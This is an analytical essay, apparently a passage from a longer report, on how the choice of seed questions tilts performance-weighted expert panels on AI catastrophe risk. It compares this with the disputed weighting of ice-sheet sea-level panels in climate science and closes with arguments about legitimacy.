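Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, tested whether the subject of the seed questions affects how well the weights work. They included many questions from outside the target's field and found no appreciable difference between weights based on relevant questions and weights based on irrelevant ones. Performance weighting beat equal weighting only on the combined score, not on statistical accuracy, so perhaps neither kind of question had identified the better-calibrated experts. The finding therefore may not mean that the choice of subject is harmless. The experts also couldn't adapt their knowledge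 to very different fields. Hemming and colleagues advise using equal weights if no relevant questions are available.

### Choices that tilt the result

The mix of subjects probably matters most. Questions about elections, wars and economic data favour generalists, who have practised on them for years. Questions about benchmarks and revenue favour trend extrapolators and, if inside knowledge helps, machine-learning engineers. Risk theorists might do best on questions about how often AI systems deceive their operators, but few of them have made numerical predictions about this.

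Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced selection of questions when a study covers several disciplines. For AI risk, those could include computer science, security, biology, economics and politics. Computer science makes up a fifth of the test if the organiser writes four questions on each discipline, but AI makes up half if the organiser splits the questions equally between AI and everything else. Both tests are balanced in some sense, but the extrapolator would much prefer the second.

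The period the test questions cover matters because people who expect fast progress score better when progress is fast, and sceptics score better when it is slow. Even one extra year can change the weights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in Jacob Steinhardt's experiment with benchmark forecasts, superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating. Weights based only on the first year would have undervalued the researchers' second-year forecasts.

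Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete depend on whether they extend the long-run trend or the faster 2025 one. The two forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.2 after three months, about 2 after one year, and 7 after three years. A three-month test would therefore barely distinguish extrapolators who rely on different trends. It would also suit generalists, because the current value is usually a good guide to the near future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, a horizon that is probably too short to help risk theorists who expect a sudden jump.

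Organisers can also ask about the past. Such questions favour machine-learning engineers who follow the research closely and may half-remember the answer. A generalist who knows little about AI has a better chance with forecasts, where everyone has to judge how much will change. Hanea and Nane prefer forecasts in the same field as the target question and treat past facts from a neighbouring field as a last resort. They warn that seed questions shouldn't just test memory, and they want a facilitator present when experts working remotely answer questions about the past, presumably so that nobody looks up the answers. An AI system on the panel would be a particular problem because it may have seen the answers in training.

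The format of the questions has less obvious effects. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Yes-or-no questions probably suit generalists, who have had the most practice with them, but the organiser then has to choose thresholds. At the end of 2025, the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified was 80.9%. Asking whether the score would pass 80% would have rewarded people who expected fast progress, while a threshold of 85% would have penalised them.

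Questions that ask for numbers favour extrapolators, partly because the format works badly for rare harms. Suppose a question asks how many people AI-assisted attacks will kill next year, and the answer is zero. Nobody can sensibly give a 5% quantile below zero, so the true value falls in everyone's lowest bin. Ten such questions would give every expert the worst possible statistical accuracy, so the weights would depend entirely on whose ranges were narrowest. Hanea and Nane describe a similar difficulty with small counts, such as the number of diseased reefs out of ten. Organisers therefore have a good practical reason to ask about large, growing quantities such as benchmark scores and revenue, which extrapolators know best.

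A strict cut-off tends to help people with low estimates. On the world-event questions in the invented example, a 5% cut-off removes the extrapolator's remaining 1% weight and lowers the pool from 0.3% to 0.12%. On the AI questions, it removes the generalist's remaining 1% weight but raises the pool only from 19.8% to 20%, because the high estimate already accounts for nearly all of the average.

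Calleo's simulations give another, more general reason to be wary of the optimised cut-off. On new questions, performance weights that kept every expert had errors about a sixth smaller than those of equal weights, but weights with the optimised cut-off did little or no better than equal weights.

### Ten misses or one surprise

If the test questions are correlated, the Classical Model can penalise a generalist many times for missing a single burst of AI progress. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey are correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability.

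Calleo proposes estimating how many independent questions a set is equivalent to and using that number in the formula instead of the actual count. In the studies of political violence, of terrorism and conflict, and of oil and economic growth, the organisers asked about the same kinds of quantities in different regions and periods. Calleo estimates that their 21, 18 and 20 seed questions were equivalent to only about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones.

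Here is what this correction would do to the ten AI questions in the invented example.

| The ten AI questions count as | Generalist's accuracy | Extrapolator's accuracy | Extrapolator's weight | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 0.006 | 0.68 | 99% | 19.8% |
| 5 questions | 0.10 | 0.86 | 89% | 17.9% |
| 1 question | 0.74 | 0.99 | 57% | 11.5% |

If the ten results really reflect one surprise, the extrapolator deserves only slightly more weight than the generalist.

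The right number for AI benchmarks is probably between one and ten. In 2025, AI Digest's forecasters underestimated progress on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench but overestimated it on SWE-Bench Verified. A single surprise that raised every score equally wouldn't produce that pattern.

Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, and can make it worse. In Calleo's simulations with the most closely related questions, 14% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with ten questions, and 68% did with 100. With independent questions, the figure should be about 5%. Calleo also shows that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no list of any length is equivalent to more than about 15 independent questions.

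The correction also can't show why an expert did badly. If every benchmark result came in above the generalist's ranges, AI may have had an unusually good year, or the generalist may always expect too little progress. All the experts are scored on the same results, so the data can't fully separate these explanations.

The correction didn't produce better pools in Calleo's simulations either. Corrected weights did about as well on new questions as the standard ones, or slightly worse, because most of the experts whom the standard score penalised too harshly really were miscalibrated. This supports the standard score, but the targets in those simulations were the same kind of question as the seeds, whereas an AI panel would use one year of benchmark results to judge estimates for 2100.

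### Whose view of AI the questions reflect

Anyone who writes a list of questions about AI has to decide what is worth asking. Epoch AI analyzed AI Digest's survey in a piece written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The piece openly describes the survey as helping to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI automates AI research, capabilities surge and serious risks follow. About half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research. The rest covered possible effects on the world, including cyberattacks, loss of control, revenue and public concern.

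These questions make sense for someone who takes that scenario seriously, and Epoch AI thinks they cover some of the most important topics even if the worldview is only partly right. But they can miss what people disagree about. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that advanced AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards such AI. Two people with these views could make the same benchmark forecasts and get the same scores. To test their disagreement, an organiser would have to ask how much work AI does in ordinary companies, or how many jobs it replaces.

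Even an organiser with no view of AI may end up with a list full of benchmark questions, because they are easy to write when the scores are public and dated. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse at predicting AI's effects on the world partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The same lack of data makes it harder to write questions about those effects.

An organiser could also bias the test on purpose. Someone who wanted a low estimate of AI risk, and knew roughly how the panel members think, could ask about world events. Cooke designed the scoring rule to discourage experts from slanting their answers, but it doesn't stop an organiser from choosing questions that favour one side.

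Honest organisers can produce the same list by following good advice. Hanea and Nane say that seed questions should be close to the target, which suggests asking about AI, but also as diverse as possible, which suggests adding other subjects. They strongly recommend consulting a couple of specialists when writing the questions, but a machine-learning engineer and a superforecaster would probably suggest very different ones.

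The losing side may suspect rigging whether the organiser picked questions for their results or out of an honest belief about what matters, and the list of questions alone can't show which happened. The two problems need different remedies. An organiser who can't see the answers in advance can't pick questions by their results, but an honest belief about what matters may still shape the choice.

### Safeguards and their limits

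One safeguard is to let each camp nominate the same number of questions, so nobody can leave out a rival's best subjects. In the invented example, this produces the tie, which seems fair because each expert is good at only one subject. But people would argue about how many camps there are and who belongs to them. Each camp would also have a reason to nominate questions it expects to win, even if they have nothing to do with catastrophe. A camp that expects a single threshold may struggle to find any short-run question that favours it, as Yudkowsky did in the debate with Christiano.

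Nominating questions would also keep some of each camp's members off the panel, since Hanea and Nane say that experts who help with the seed questions can't then give judgments. This is harder for a small group such as the risk theorists than for superforecasters or engineers. The camps could suggest only subjects and leave the wording to an outsider, but the outsider would then have considerable influence.

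Organisers can also fix the list of questions in advance and publish it, which prevents them from dropping awkward questions once they know the results. This works best with forecasts, since experts could look up the answers to published questions about the past. An organiser could deposit questions about the past with an independent body and publish them after the test. Hanea and Nane recommend making all questions public and reporting whether each concerns the past or the future, and whether it comes from the target's own field or a neighbouring one. Some older studies didn't publish their questions.

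The scoring rules need to be set at the same time, because results are often less clear than they look. AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework, so the question had no answer. The final figure for RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research, covered only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI changed the 2025 result for OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its analysis. That change would have turned a hit into a miss for an expert whose 95th percentile was 70%.

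A published list of test questions can still be one-sided. Publication lets critics object before the results come in, which makes their objections more credible, but the organiser doesn't have to accept them. Experts who think the list is unfair may refuse to take part, and the panel then loses the people whose disagreement prompted the exercise.

After the test, the organiser can recompute the weights with each question removed in turn, and then with each family of related questions removed. In the invented example, removing just one of the twenty questions can move the pool from 10.1% to either 0.12% or 20% under a 5% cut-off. Removing the AI family would give 0.3%, and removing the world-event family would give 19.8%. A policymaker who saw these figures would know not to treat the 10.1% as a measurement.

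Removing whole families is important because removing related questions one at a time can hide their combined influence. If one surprise raised ten benchmark scores, removing any one of them leaves nine others that favour the same expert. Calleo similarly argues that cross-validation should keep related questions together. If an analyst randomly splits them between setting the weights and checking them, the check rewards people who were right about one shared surprise.

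But somebody has to define the families. Company revenue could belong with benchmarks, as in the invented example, or with economic data. In the study of terrorism and conflict, Calleo tried several ways of deciding which questions were related. One expert scored 0.079 when this depended on the type of quantity, the region and the period together, but 0.017 when it depended on type alone. With a 5% cut-off, that expert's influence would depend on a technical choice that reasonable analysts could make differently.

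These checks also can't detect when the whole list is too narrow. If all twenty questions concern benchmarks, the extrapolator will probably stay ahead whichever one the organiser removes. The result will look robust, even though questions on a different subject might have reversed it.

Another option is to treat the weights as uncertain. Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, point out that a new set of similar seed questions would most likely produce different weights. They pull each expert's weight towards an average for the panel, and pull hardest on the least certain weights. They expected this to improve the pooled judgments, but a test on two studies was inconclusive. The method can't resolve disagreement about which subject the questions should come from, because it only deals with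 the luck of drawing questions from an agreed subject.

The most informative safeguard is to report the results separately for each family. Readers would see the 0.3% and the 19.8% beside the combined figure and understand that the experts are good at different things. Hanea and Nane go further and suggest considering separate panels for different disciplines, each with its own seed questions.

But each family needs enough questions of its own. With only five, an expert whose ranges were too low on two of them would still score 0.10, above a cut-off of 0.05. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* found a similar problem when it pooled answers from language models. With five seed questions per subject, separate weights for each subject gave 85.9% correct answers, while a single set of weights gave 86.5%. With fifty per subject, separate weights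 did better, at 87.4% to 86.8%. Language models can easily answer that many, but few professors would agree to answer fifty questions on each of five subjects.

None of these safeguards can determine which family is most relevant to an AI catastrophe. Hanea and Nane would count questions about *Salmonella* cases in a country's provinces as coming from a neighbouring subject if the target were the number of cases in the whole country. By that strict standard, benchmark scores and election results are both only distantly related to human extinction.

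People would therefore have to judge relevance for themselves, and their views about AI would affect their judgment. Someone who thinks the danger depends on how fast AI improves will prefer the benchmark questions, while someone who thinks it depends on how governments and companies respond will prefer questions about world events. Suppose we average the two families' pools according to how relevant we consider each one. If the AI questions get 20% of the relevance, the pool is 4.2%, and if they get 80%, it is 15.9%. The organiser would need to defend the relevance split as carefully as the experts' weights. If the camps can't agree on any relevant questions, Hemming and colleagues would advise going back to equal weights, which give a pool of 10.1%.

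## How disputed weightings were received in other fields of policy

Ice-sheet scientists have argued in print about whether to weight experts by test scores or count them all equally. The dispute began in 2013 with a forecast of how much melting ice will raise sea levels. Figures from a later weighted panel appeared in the main international assessment of climate science. As with AI risk, the experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes, and nobody can check their answers until 2100.

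### Thirteen experts and four seed questions

Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*, used the Classical Model because computer models couldn't yet predict reliably how ice sheets would behave. Of the 26 leading experts they invited, 14 answered a first survey in 2010, and 13 of those answered the same questions again in 2012. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for how quickly the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising sea level in 2100.

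Bamber and Aspinall set the weights with only four seed questions, and acknowledged that more would have been better. One was how much ice Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10. Four questions are too few to separate good experts from bad ones. Suppose the true value is above an expert's range on two questions, just below the median on the third and just above it on the fourth. The expert's ranges have missed half the time instead of one time in ten, but the expert's statistical accuracy is still 0.08, above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

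According to the weighted pool, the ice sheets would be adding 5.4 millimetres a year to sea level in 2100, with a 5% chance of 17.6 millimetres or more. Coastal planners need the total rise, so Bamber and Aspinall assumed the rate would climb in a straight line from its recent level of 0.9 millimetres a year. At the high end, that gives an average of about 9.3 millimetres a year, or 83 centimetres over the 90 years from 2010. They published a median total of 29 centimetres and a 95th percentile of 84 centimetres.

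The weights also changed the answer to a politically important question, whether the recent loss of ice was a long-term trend or natural variation. With equal weights, the experts put the chance of a long-term trend at about 60% in both surveys. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012. Anyone who saw only the performance-weighted result from 2010 would have concluded that the ice loss was probably natural variation.

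### The complaint about hidden disagreement

In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, the Dutch researchers de Vries and van de Wal (2015) objected mainly that Bamber and Aspinall had hardly discussed how strongly the experts disagreed. The experts differed so widely on how much ice Antarctica might lose that de Vries and van de Wal thought "we do not know" would have been close to the truth. Morgan makes much the same objection to pooling in general.

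De Vries and van de Wal also thought that a few experts had too much influence over the high end of the estimates. For both Antarctic ice sheets, the weighted 95th percentile lay near the top of the range of all the experts' answers. De Vries and van de Wal attributed this to a few experts who gave very high estimates and "also happened to have obtained a relatively high weight".

Their alternative counted every expert equally and reported a range for each percentile, to show how much the experts differed. For the 95th percentile, the middle of that range was 53 centimetres. The middle half of the range ran from 38 to 77, which excluded the original figure of 84. Equal weighting therefore lowered the high-end figure by 31 centimetres, but it raised the median forecast from 29 centimetres to 35.

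In a second paper, *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall and R. M. Cooke*, de Vries and van de Wal (2016) pointed out that only five of the 13 experts had weights large enough to matter, and that some had a weight of zero. If only one expert had passed the test, they wrote, the study would essentially have presented that person's view. They thought that five was also a small number, and that Bamber and Aspinall should have discussed it.

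The weighting left eight experts with almost no influence. Nobody in the published exchange identifies themselves as one of the eight, so the exchange doesn't show whether they objected, agreed or even knew. The people who complained in public did so as readers of the study.

### How the weighted panel's supporters replied

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. They first corrected the critics' claim that the weights partly reflected how experts rated their own expertise and confidence. The survey asked for self-ratings, but the analysts hadn't used them, and they were uncorrelated with the weights. If two specialists in the same field could misunderstand where the weights came from, the audience for a weighted AI forecast probably would too.

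Bamber and colleagues' main criticism was that the alternative method amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles. Suppose one expert is sure that the sea will rise by 0 to 20 centimetres, and another is sure it will rise by 80 to 100. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 40 to 60 centimetres, which both experts consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities instead would put half the probability on each expert's range. Bamber and colleagues tested quantile averaging on the seed questions of 33 professional panels, including the 2013 one. For 18 of the panels, the resulting pool scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy.

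That is a good argument against the replacement, but it doesn't address the complaint about disclosure. Readers could reject the 53 centimetres and still want to know that five people had supplied most of the 84 centimetres.

Bamber and colleagues also said that if a panel split into "two schools of thought" whose ranges didn't overlap, they would normally take this as a sign that the question was ambiguous or that the experts knew different things. They would then go back to the experts before pooling their estimates. They said this hadn't happened with the ice sheets. A split like this has clearly happened with AI risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute tried the same remedy in 2023. It went back to both camps for eight weeks, and the gap barely closed.

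In their response, the critics accepted that analysts should test experts, said they had never meant to question the Classical Model's robustness, and admitted that "consensus distribution" may have been a bad name for their method. But they reported a more basic problem, which was that they couldn't reproduce the performance-weighted averages from the published answers and weights. They couldn't reproduce the equally weighted ones either, although these should have been simple averages of the numbers in the tables. They had asked Bamber and Aspinall for details before publishing their first paper, without success.

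They acknowledged that they might have missed something. Still, Cooke's first condition for a rational consensus is that others can see and reproduce every step, and two competent outsiders had tried and failed to do so.

### How much a few experts drove the high end

De Vries and van de Wal changed the weights, the rule for combining the answers and the curves they fitted to the experts' quantiles all at once, so the 31 centimetres between 84 and 53 can't be attributed to the weights alone. Three quantiles don't determine a whole distribution, so an analyst has to assume its shape, including the lowest value it allows. When de Vries and van de Wal kept the published weighted quantiles and changed only this assumption, the high-end figure ranged from 70 to 117 centimetres, a spread of 47 centimetres, which is larger than the gap between the two sides.

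Bamber and colleagues replied that their software didn't require anyone to choose a lowest value. They agreed that other curves were possible and that the question deserved more work.

The supplement to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports a small trial that gives a cleaner comparison. Nine experts answered questions about 3°C of warming, and their answers were combined both ways with nothing else changed.

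| Analysis | Weights | Median (cm) | 95th percentile (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 study, as published | Performance; five of 13 experts mattered | 29 | 84 |
| 2013 study, lowest value set by an exact fit | Performance | 29 | 117 |
| De Vries and van de Wal's alternative | Equal | 35 | 53 |
| Trial with nine experts | Equal | 58 | 112 |
| Trial with nine experts | Performance; two of nine experts counted | 31 | 72 |

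In the trial, performance weighting lowered the high end by more than a third, the opposite of what the critics' comparison suggests for 2013. The difference is probably because the two comparisons gave experts equal weight in different ways. Suppose nine experts out of ten are sure that the rise will stay below a metre and the tenth is sure that it won't. Averaging their probabilities gives a 10% chance of more than a metre, so the 95th percentile is above a metre. If the median of their answers is used instead, the tenth expert has no effect. De Vries and van de Wal's method was closer to this second approach, so a few very high answers had little effect on the result.

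Five people had nearly all the weight in 2013, so a few experts almost certainly had a strong influence on the 84-centimetre figure. The published papers don't show how strong, because neither side published a version of the calculation that changed only the weights, and the critics couldn't build one from the tables. An organiser of an AI panel could easily avoid this part of the dispute by also publishing the equally weighted result from the same calculation.

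The critics also thought that Bamber and Aspinall should have asked the experts directly for the total rise by 2100, as another survey had done, and used the answers to check the calculated total. The same check would suit AI risk models such as SaferAI's, which build a total from many separate estimates.

### A larger panel and a lower cut-off

The 2019 study was much bigger. Twenty-two experts attended two-day workshops in Washington or near London in early 2018. The organisers had invited nine more, but four couldn't come and five didn't want to. The experts answered 16 seed questions instead of four. They discussed the target questions as a group, then answered them in private. On the second day they saw preliminary results with both equal and performance weights and could still revise their answers, but few did.

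The standard procedure would have set the cut-off at 0.399 and given all the weight to two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 instead, which gave weight to eight experts, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. They said they wanted wider representation, including experts from both workshops. They didn't present this as a response to the earlier criticism, although the choice partly addresses it.

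The wider panel performed almost as well as the two-expert version. Its combined score for accuracy and informativeness was 0.480, compared with 0.491, and its ranges were only moderately wider. Removing any one seed question changed the result far less than the experts differed from one another. If an AI panel found the same, its organisers would have little reason to let one or two people decide the outcome.

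Fourteen of the 22 experts still got no weight, in most cases because of their scores. The study named all the participants but labeled their scores with ID numbers instead of names, so readers can't tell who the fourteen were.

Even with eight experts, one person's mistake could matter. Four of the 22 had misread what the organisers meant by "discharge", counting all the ice that flows into the sea instead of only the part that raises sea level. (Ice resting below sea level already displaces some water, so only part of it raises sea level when it flows out.) One of the four had a high score and a large weight, so the team had to correct that expert's Antarctic figures using a computer model. Under equal weights, that expert's misreading would have had less effect because the weight would have been shared among many more people.

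The new panel estimated that with 5°C of warming, the ice sheets would add a median of 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 95th percentile of 178 centimetres. For 2°C, the figures were 26 and 81. Including other causes, such as the expansion of warming seawater, raised the 95th percentile for 5°C to more than two metres. Bamber and colleagues recommended that planners use scenarios above that level.

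The panel also answered the question about trends again. Eighteen of the 22 thought that Greenland's faster ice loss came largely or entirely from external forcing, which would make it a long-term trend, but the panel remained evenly divided about West Antarctica. The Greenland result is closer to the equally weighted answer from 2010 than to the weighted one. It can't show which answer was right, because it is a later count of opinions rather than a measurement.

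### Keeping every expert above the cut-off

Some organisers go further than the 2019 study and exclude nobody. Cooke said in 2008 that some practitioners, "most notably W. Aspinall", set the cut-off so low that every expert keeps some weight. He thought this wasn't really consistent with the theory under which honesty is the best strategy, but added that it "has worked well in practice".

Cooke didn't say what had worked well. He may have meant that the pools were accurate, that experts were happier to take part, or both. The remark shows that an experienced organiser was willing to give up a theoretical guarantee to avoid excluding anyone. This fits the idea that people accept a small weight more easily than a weight of zero, but doesn't prove it, because Cooke gave neither Aspinall's reasons nor the experts' reactions.

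Keeping every expert in the pool can also leave some with almost no influence. In the 2019 study, scores for statistical accuracy spanned seven orders of magnitude, so with no cut-off the lowest scorer would have had roughly a ten-millionth of the highest scorer's weight. If an AI panel's pooled estimate is 0.5%, a risk theorist who says 90% and joins with 1% of the weight would raise it to about 1.4%. With a ten-millionth of the weight, the same theorist would raise it by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, and could justifiably call the inclusion meaningless.

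Lowering the cut-off gives people real influence only if their scores are reasonably close. Otherwise the organiser would also have to set a minimum weight that doesn't depend on how well people score.

### What the IPCC did with the figures

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave low confidence to projections based on the 2019 expert panel in its sixth assessment. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 09* (2021) describes structured expert judgement as a formal, calibrated method, but the chapter's main projections include only processes that scientists can quantify with at least medium confidence.

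It gave two reasons. Individual experts might have accounted for processes that nobody can yet quantify well, and nobody had examined the experts' reasoning in detail. Both reasons would apply just as much to a panel with equal weights, so neither is an objection to weighting people by test scores.

The second problem was partly fixable. The 2018 workshops had asked experts to explain their reasoning. *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022), published a year after the assessment, draws on the panel to study the sources of the uncertainty. An AI panel would avoid this delay if it published its members' reasoning with its numbers.

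The IPCC still used the panel's numbers as what it called a sensitivity case. Here are its projections of total sea level rise by 2100 if emissions are very high.

| Basis for the ice-sheet figures | Median (m) | 17th–83rd percentile (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Processes with at least medium confidence | 0.77 | 0.63–1.02 |
| An Antarctic model in which tall ice cliffs collapse | 0.99 | 0.82–1.19 |
| The 2019 expert panel | 1.01 | 0.70–1.61 |
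| The IPCC's published low-confidence range | 0.88 | 0.63–1.61 |

For the last row, the IPCC took the outer limits of the different methods instead of averaging them. This avoids deciding how much each method should count, but it produces a wide range. The upper limit of 1.61 metres comes from the expert panel, and is based on ice-sheet estimates from eight people chosen by their scores on 16 test questions.

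The effect was much smaller under low emissions, where the panel's median was 0.53 metres and the main projection was 0.44. The experts and the models differed most in the scenario where the ice sheets might behave in ways nobody has observed, which is also where it is hardest to tell which estimate is right.

The warning about higher outcomes spread beyond the technical chapter. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, quotes the IPCC's statement that unlikely but damaging ice-sheet processes could together add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 if emissions are high. In an article about an ethnographic study of the IPCC's authors at work, Clase reports that the summary for policymakers included a graph combining the confident projections with worst-case ones. Michael Oppenheimer, who co-wrote both that study and the 2019 paper, argues in Princeton University's *New Study Unveils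 the Human and Scientific Dimensions of IPCC Sea Level Rise Projections* that science and the public benefit when the process of making such judgments is transparent.

Planners then worked from the assessment. A US government page, *IPCC AR6 Sea Level Projections*, describes five scenarios for 2100, from 0.3 to 2.0 metres, based on an evaluation of the IPCC's projections and science. The top scenario is slightly below what Bamber and colleagues had recommended, which was more than two metres. The IPCC drew on several kinds of evidence, so it would be wrong to credit or blame the expert panel for the two-metre figure.

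Labels such as "low confidence" can also disappear before projections reach planners. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) reviews how regional assessments and policy guidance simplify the IPCC's projections for practical use. A city that has to choose the height of a sea wall needs one number. An AI regulator may too, so a careful label on a weighted forecast wouldn't guarantee that people keep using the forecast carefully.

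Van de Wal, one of the original critics, later wrote about expert panels in milder terms. In a paper on high-end sea-level rise, van de Wal and colleagues (2022) cited the 2019 study and described structured expert elicitation as an alternative approach that tries to capture uncertainty models can't constrain. This description recognizes the method's purpose to some extent, but it doesn't show whether van de Wal now accepts the weights.

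### Nuclear accidents and the Montserrat volcano

Two older cases are less well documented, and the accounts come from Bamber and colleagues, who use the method themselves. The first concerns computer codes that estimate the consequences of accidents at nuclear power plants. Before European analysts adopted the Classical Model to study the uncertainty in these codes, the authorities in Brussels required two parallel exercises. Different teams ran the exercises, following the same protocol but recruiting their own experts.

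This was a demanding test because it checked whether the answer depended on who organised the panel and whom they invited, which cross-validation can't show. Bamber and colleagues report that the two groups' results converged strongly. They also say the approach is far beyond most budgets.

They don't report which nuclear experts lost influence or how those people reacted. The case therefore shows only what one authority wanted to see before the method went into use. On AI risk, a second team might well reach a different result from the first. If one team recruited mostly superforecasters and the other mostly safety researchers, their pooled estimates could differ by a factor of ten or more, and it would be better to learn this before a government relied on either.

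On Montserrat, scientists used the same method in more than 70 exercises over 14 years to assess the risks from the volcano. Some experts joined or left during that time, and Bamber and colleagues describe the method's performance as consistent. Such long use is decent evidence that the people responsible for the assessments found the method workable, but not that volcanologists with low scores thought their weights were fair, since they may have had other reasons to keep taking part.

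### How far this carries to AI

In the one case with a full public record, the critics mostly objected to how the organisers had used and reported the weights, and didn't argue that testing experts was wrong. They criticised the small number of influential experts, the missing discussion of disagreement, the analysts' own assumptions and the tables they couldn't reproduce. Brussels asked for an independent repeat, and the IPCC published the figures separately from its main projections, so neither simply accepted or rejected the weighted results.

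An AI panel should expect all of these complaints and at least one more, that its seed questions favour one side. Neither de Vries nor van de Wal argued this. People who disagree about Antarctica can still recognise a question about Iceland's ice caps as glaciology. AI experts have no equally neutral subject, since questions about benchmark scores and questions about elections each favour a different camp.

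The stakes would also be higher for AI. The two sides' high-end figures in the ice-sheet dispute were 84 and 53 centimetres, a ratio of about 1.6. A planner who chose the wrong one would build a sea wall somewhat too high or too low. Choosing between 0.12% and 20% could decide whether a government treats AI as an emergency.

AI experts' public roles further weaken the comparison. Many work for companies whose products might face restrictions because of the forecast, or have spent years campaigning for such restrictions. Some have published their estimates, which makes it hard to keep scores anonymous. A glaciologist identified only by a number can stay anonymous, but if a panel reports that Expert 14 gives a 99.9% chance of catastrophe and got no weight, many readers will guess who it is. The expert would then have to explain a public failure, which rivals could use against them.

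Some people would avoid that risk by refusing to take part. Only half of the experts invited in 2010 completed both ice-sheet surveys, and Bamber and Aspinall don't say why. Five experts declined to attend in 2018. Refusals do more damage when they come mainly from one side. Suppose an organiser invites ten sceptics who say 0.12% and ten worried experts who say 20%. If half of the worried experts refuse, the plain average falls from 10.1% to 6.7% before anyone answers a seed question.

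The IPCC's solution would also be hard to copy for AI catastrophe. The IPCC could label the expert panel's figures as low confidence because it had better-understood projections to put first. Quantitative models of AI catastrophe, such as SaferAI's, take many of their inputs from expert judgment, so a government that set the weighted panel aside would mostly be left with the same experts' opinions, combined in some other way.

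## What would make a weighting legitimate

Calling a weighting legitimate can mean that it makes the pooled estimate more accurate, that the experts have reason to accept it, or that the public has reason to accept decisions based on it.

Suppose a test gives nearly all the weight to two engineers from one AI company, and they are in fact the best judges on the panel. The other members could still object if the organiser wrote the questions without consulting them. Now suppose every member agreed to the questions in advance, but the government uses the panel's estimate to stop a small company from releasing its models. That company never agreed to the test, and it can fairly ask why two people from a competitor had so much influence.

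In *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, Martini and Sprenger (2015) also separate a pooling method's accuracy from its acceptability to the group. Their extreme case is a dictator. If the dictator is far more competent than everyone else, their judgment might be the most accurate available, but people would usually reject the arrangement anyway.

### Why a layperson might trust the scores

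A minister who hears one expert say 0.12% and another say 20% usually can't judge their arguments. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) suggests that the best evidence for choosing between them may be their past track records. He answers the objection that checking those records takes the same expertise by pointing out that laypeople can check some answers later. Most people today couldn't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Somebody who keeps getting such answers right, especially when there were many possible wrong ones, must know something the rest of us don't.

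Seed questions work the same way, since a minister who couldn't have forecast a benchmark score can still read the published result. Goldman admits that laypeople seldom have track records to consult. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. A calibration test would give the minister such a record. But nobody can check the catastrophe question until 2100, so the minister still has to assume that skill on the seed questions carries over to that one.

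Goldman also explains why weighting experts equally isn't a safe default. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to predict an event when it is going to happen as when it isn't. If a second, equally good expert independently makes the same prediction, the combined evidence is 16 to 1. If the second expert believes whatever the first one does, it stays at 4 to 1. Ten people who took their view of AI risk from the same writer may therefore provide little more evidence than one, but equal weighting counts all ten.

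Imperfect weights can still improve on equal ones. Martini and Sprenger report a result by Dominik Klein and Sprenger that any weights between equal and ideal ones beat equal weights, provided the experts' errors are independent and don't lean in one direction. For two experts with typical errors of 1 and 2, the ideal split is 80–20, so 60–40 or 70–30 would also be an improvement. Still, Martini and Sprenger put the burden of proof on whoever wants unequal weights, because Cooke's method needs a precisely defined problem and relevant seed questions. AI catastrophe is barely defined precisely enough, and people dispute whether relevant seed questions can be found for it.

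### Why knowing better isn't enough

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to decide. He calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more about medicine than their patients do, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund argued that even if Catholics are right about what the laws should be, this doesn't make them legitimate rulers of everyone else.

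Estlund thinks a claim to authority has to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, but many mistaken ones do. On an AI panel, an estimate of 0.01% or 90% shouldn't disqualify anyone. The organisers convened the panel because reasonable people disagree that much.

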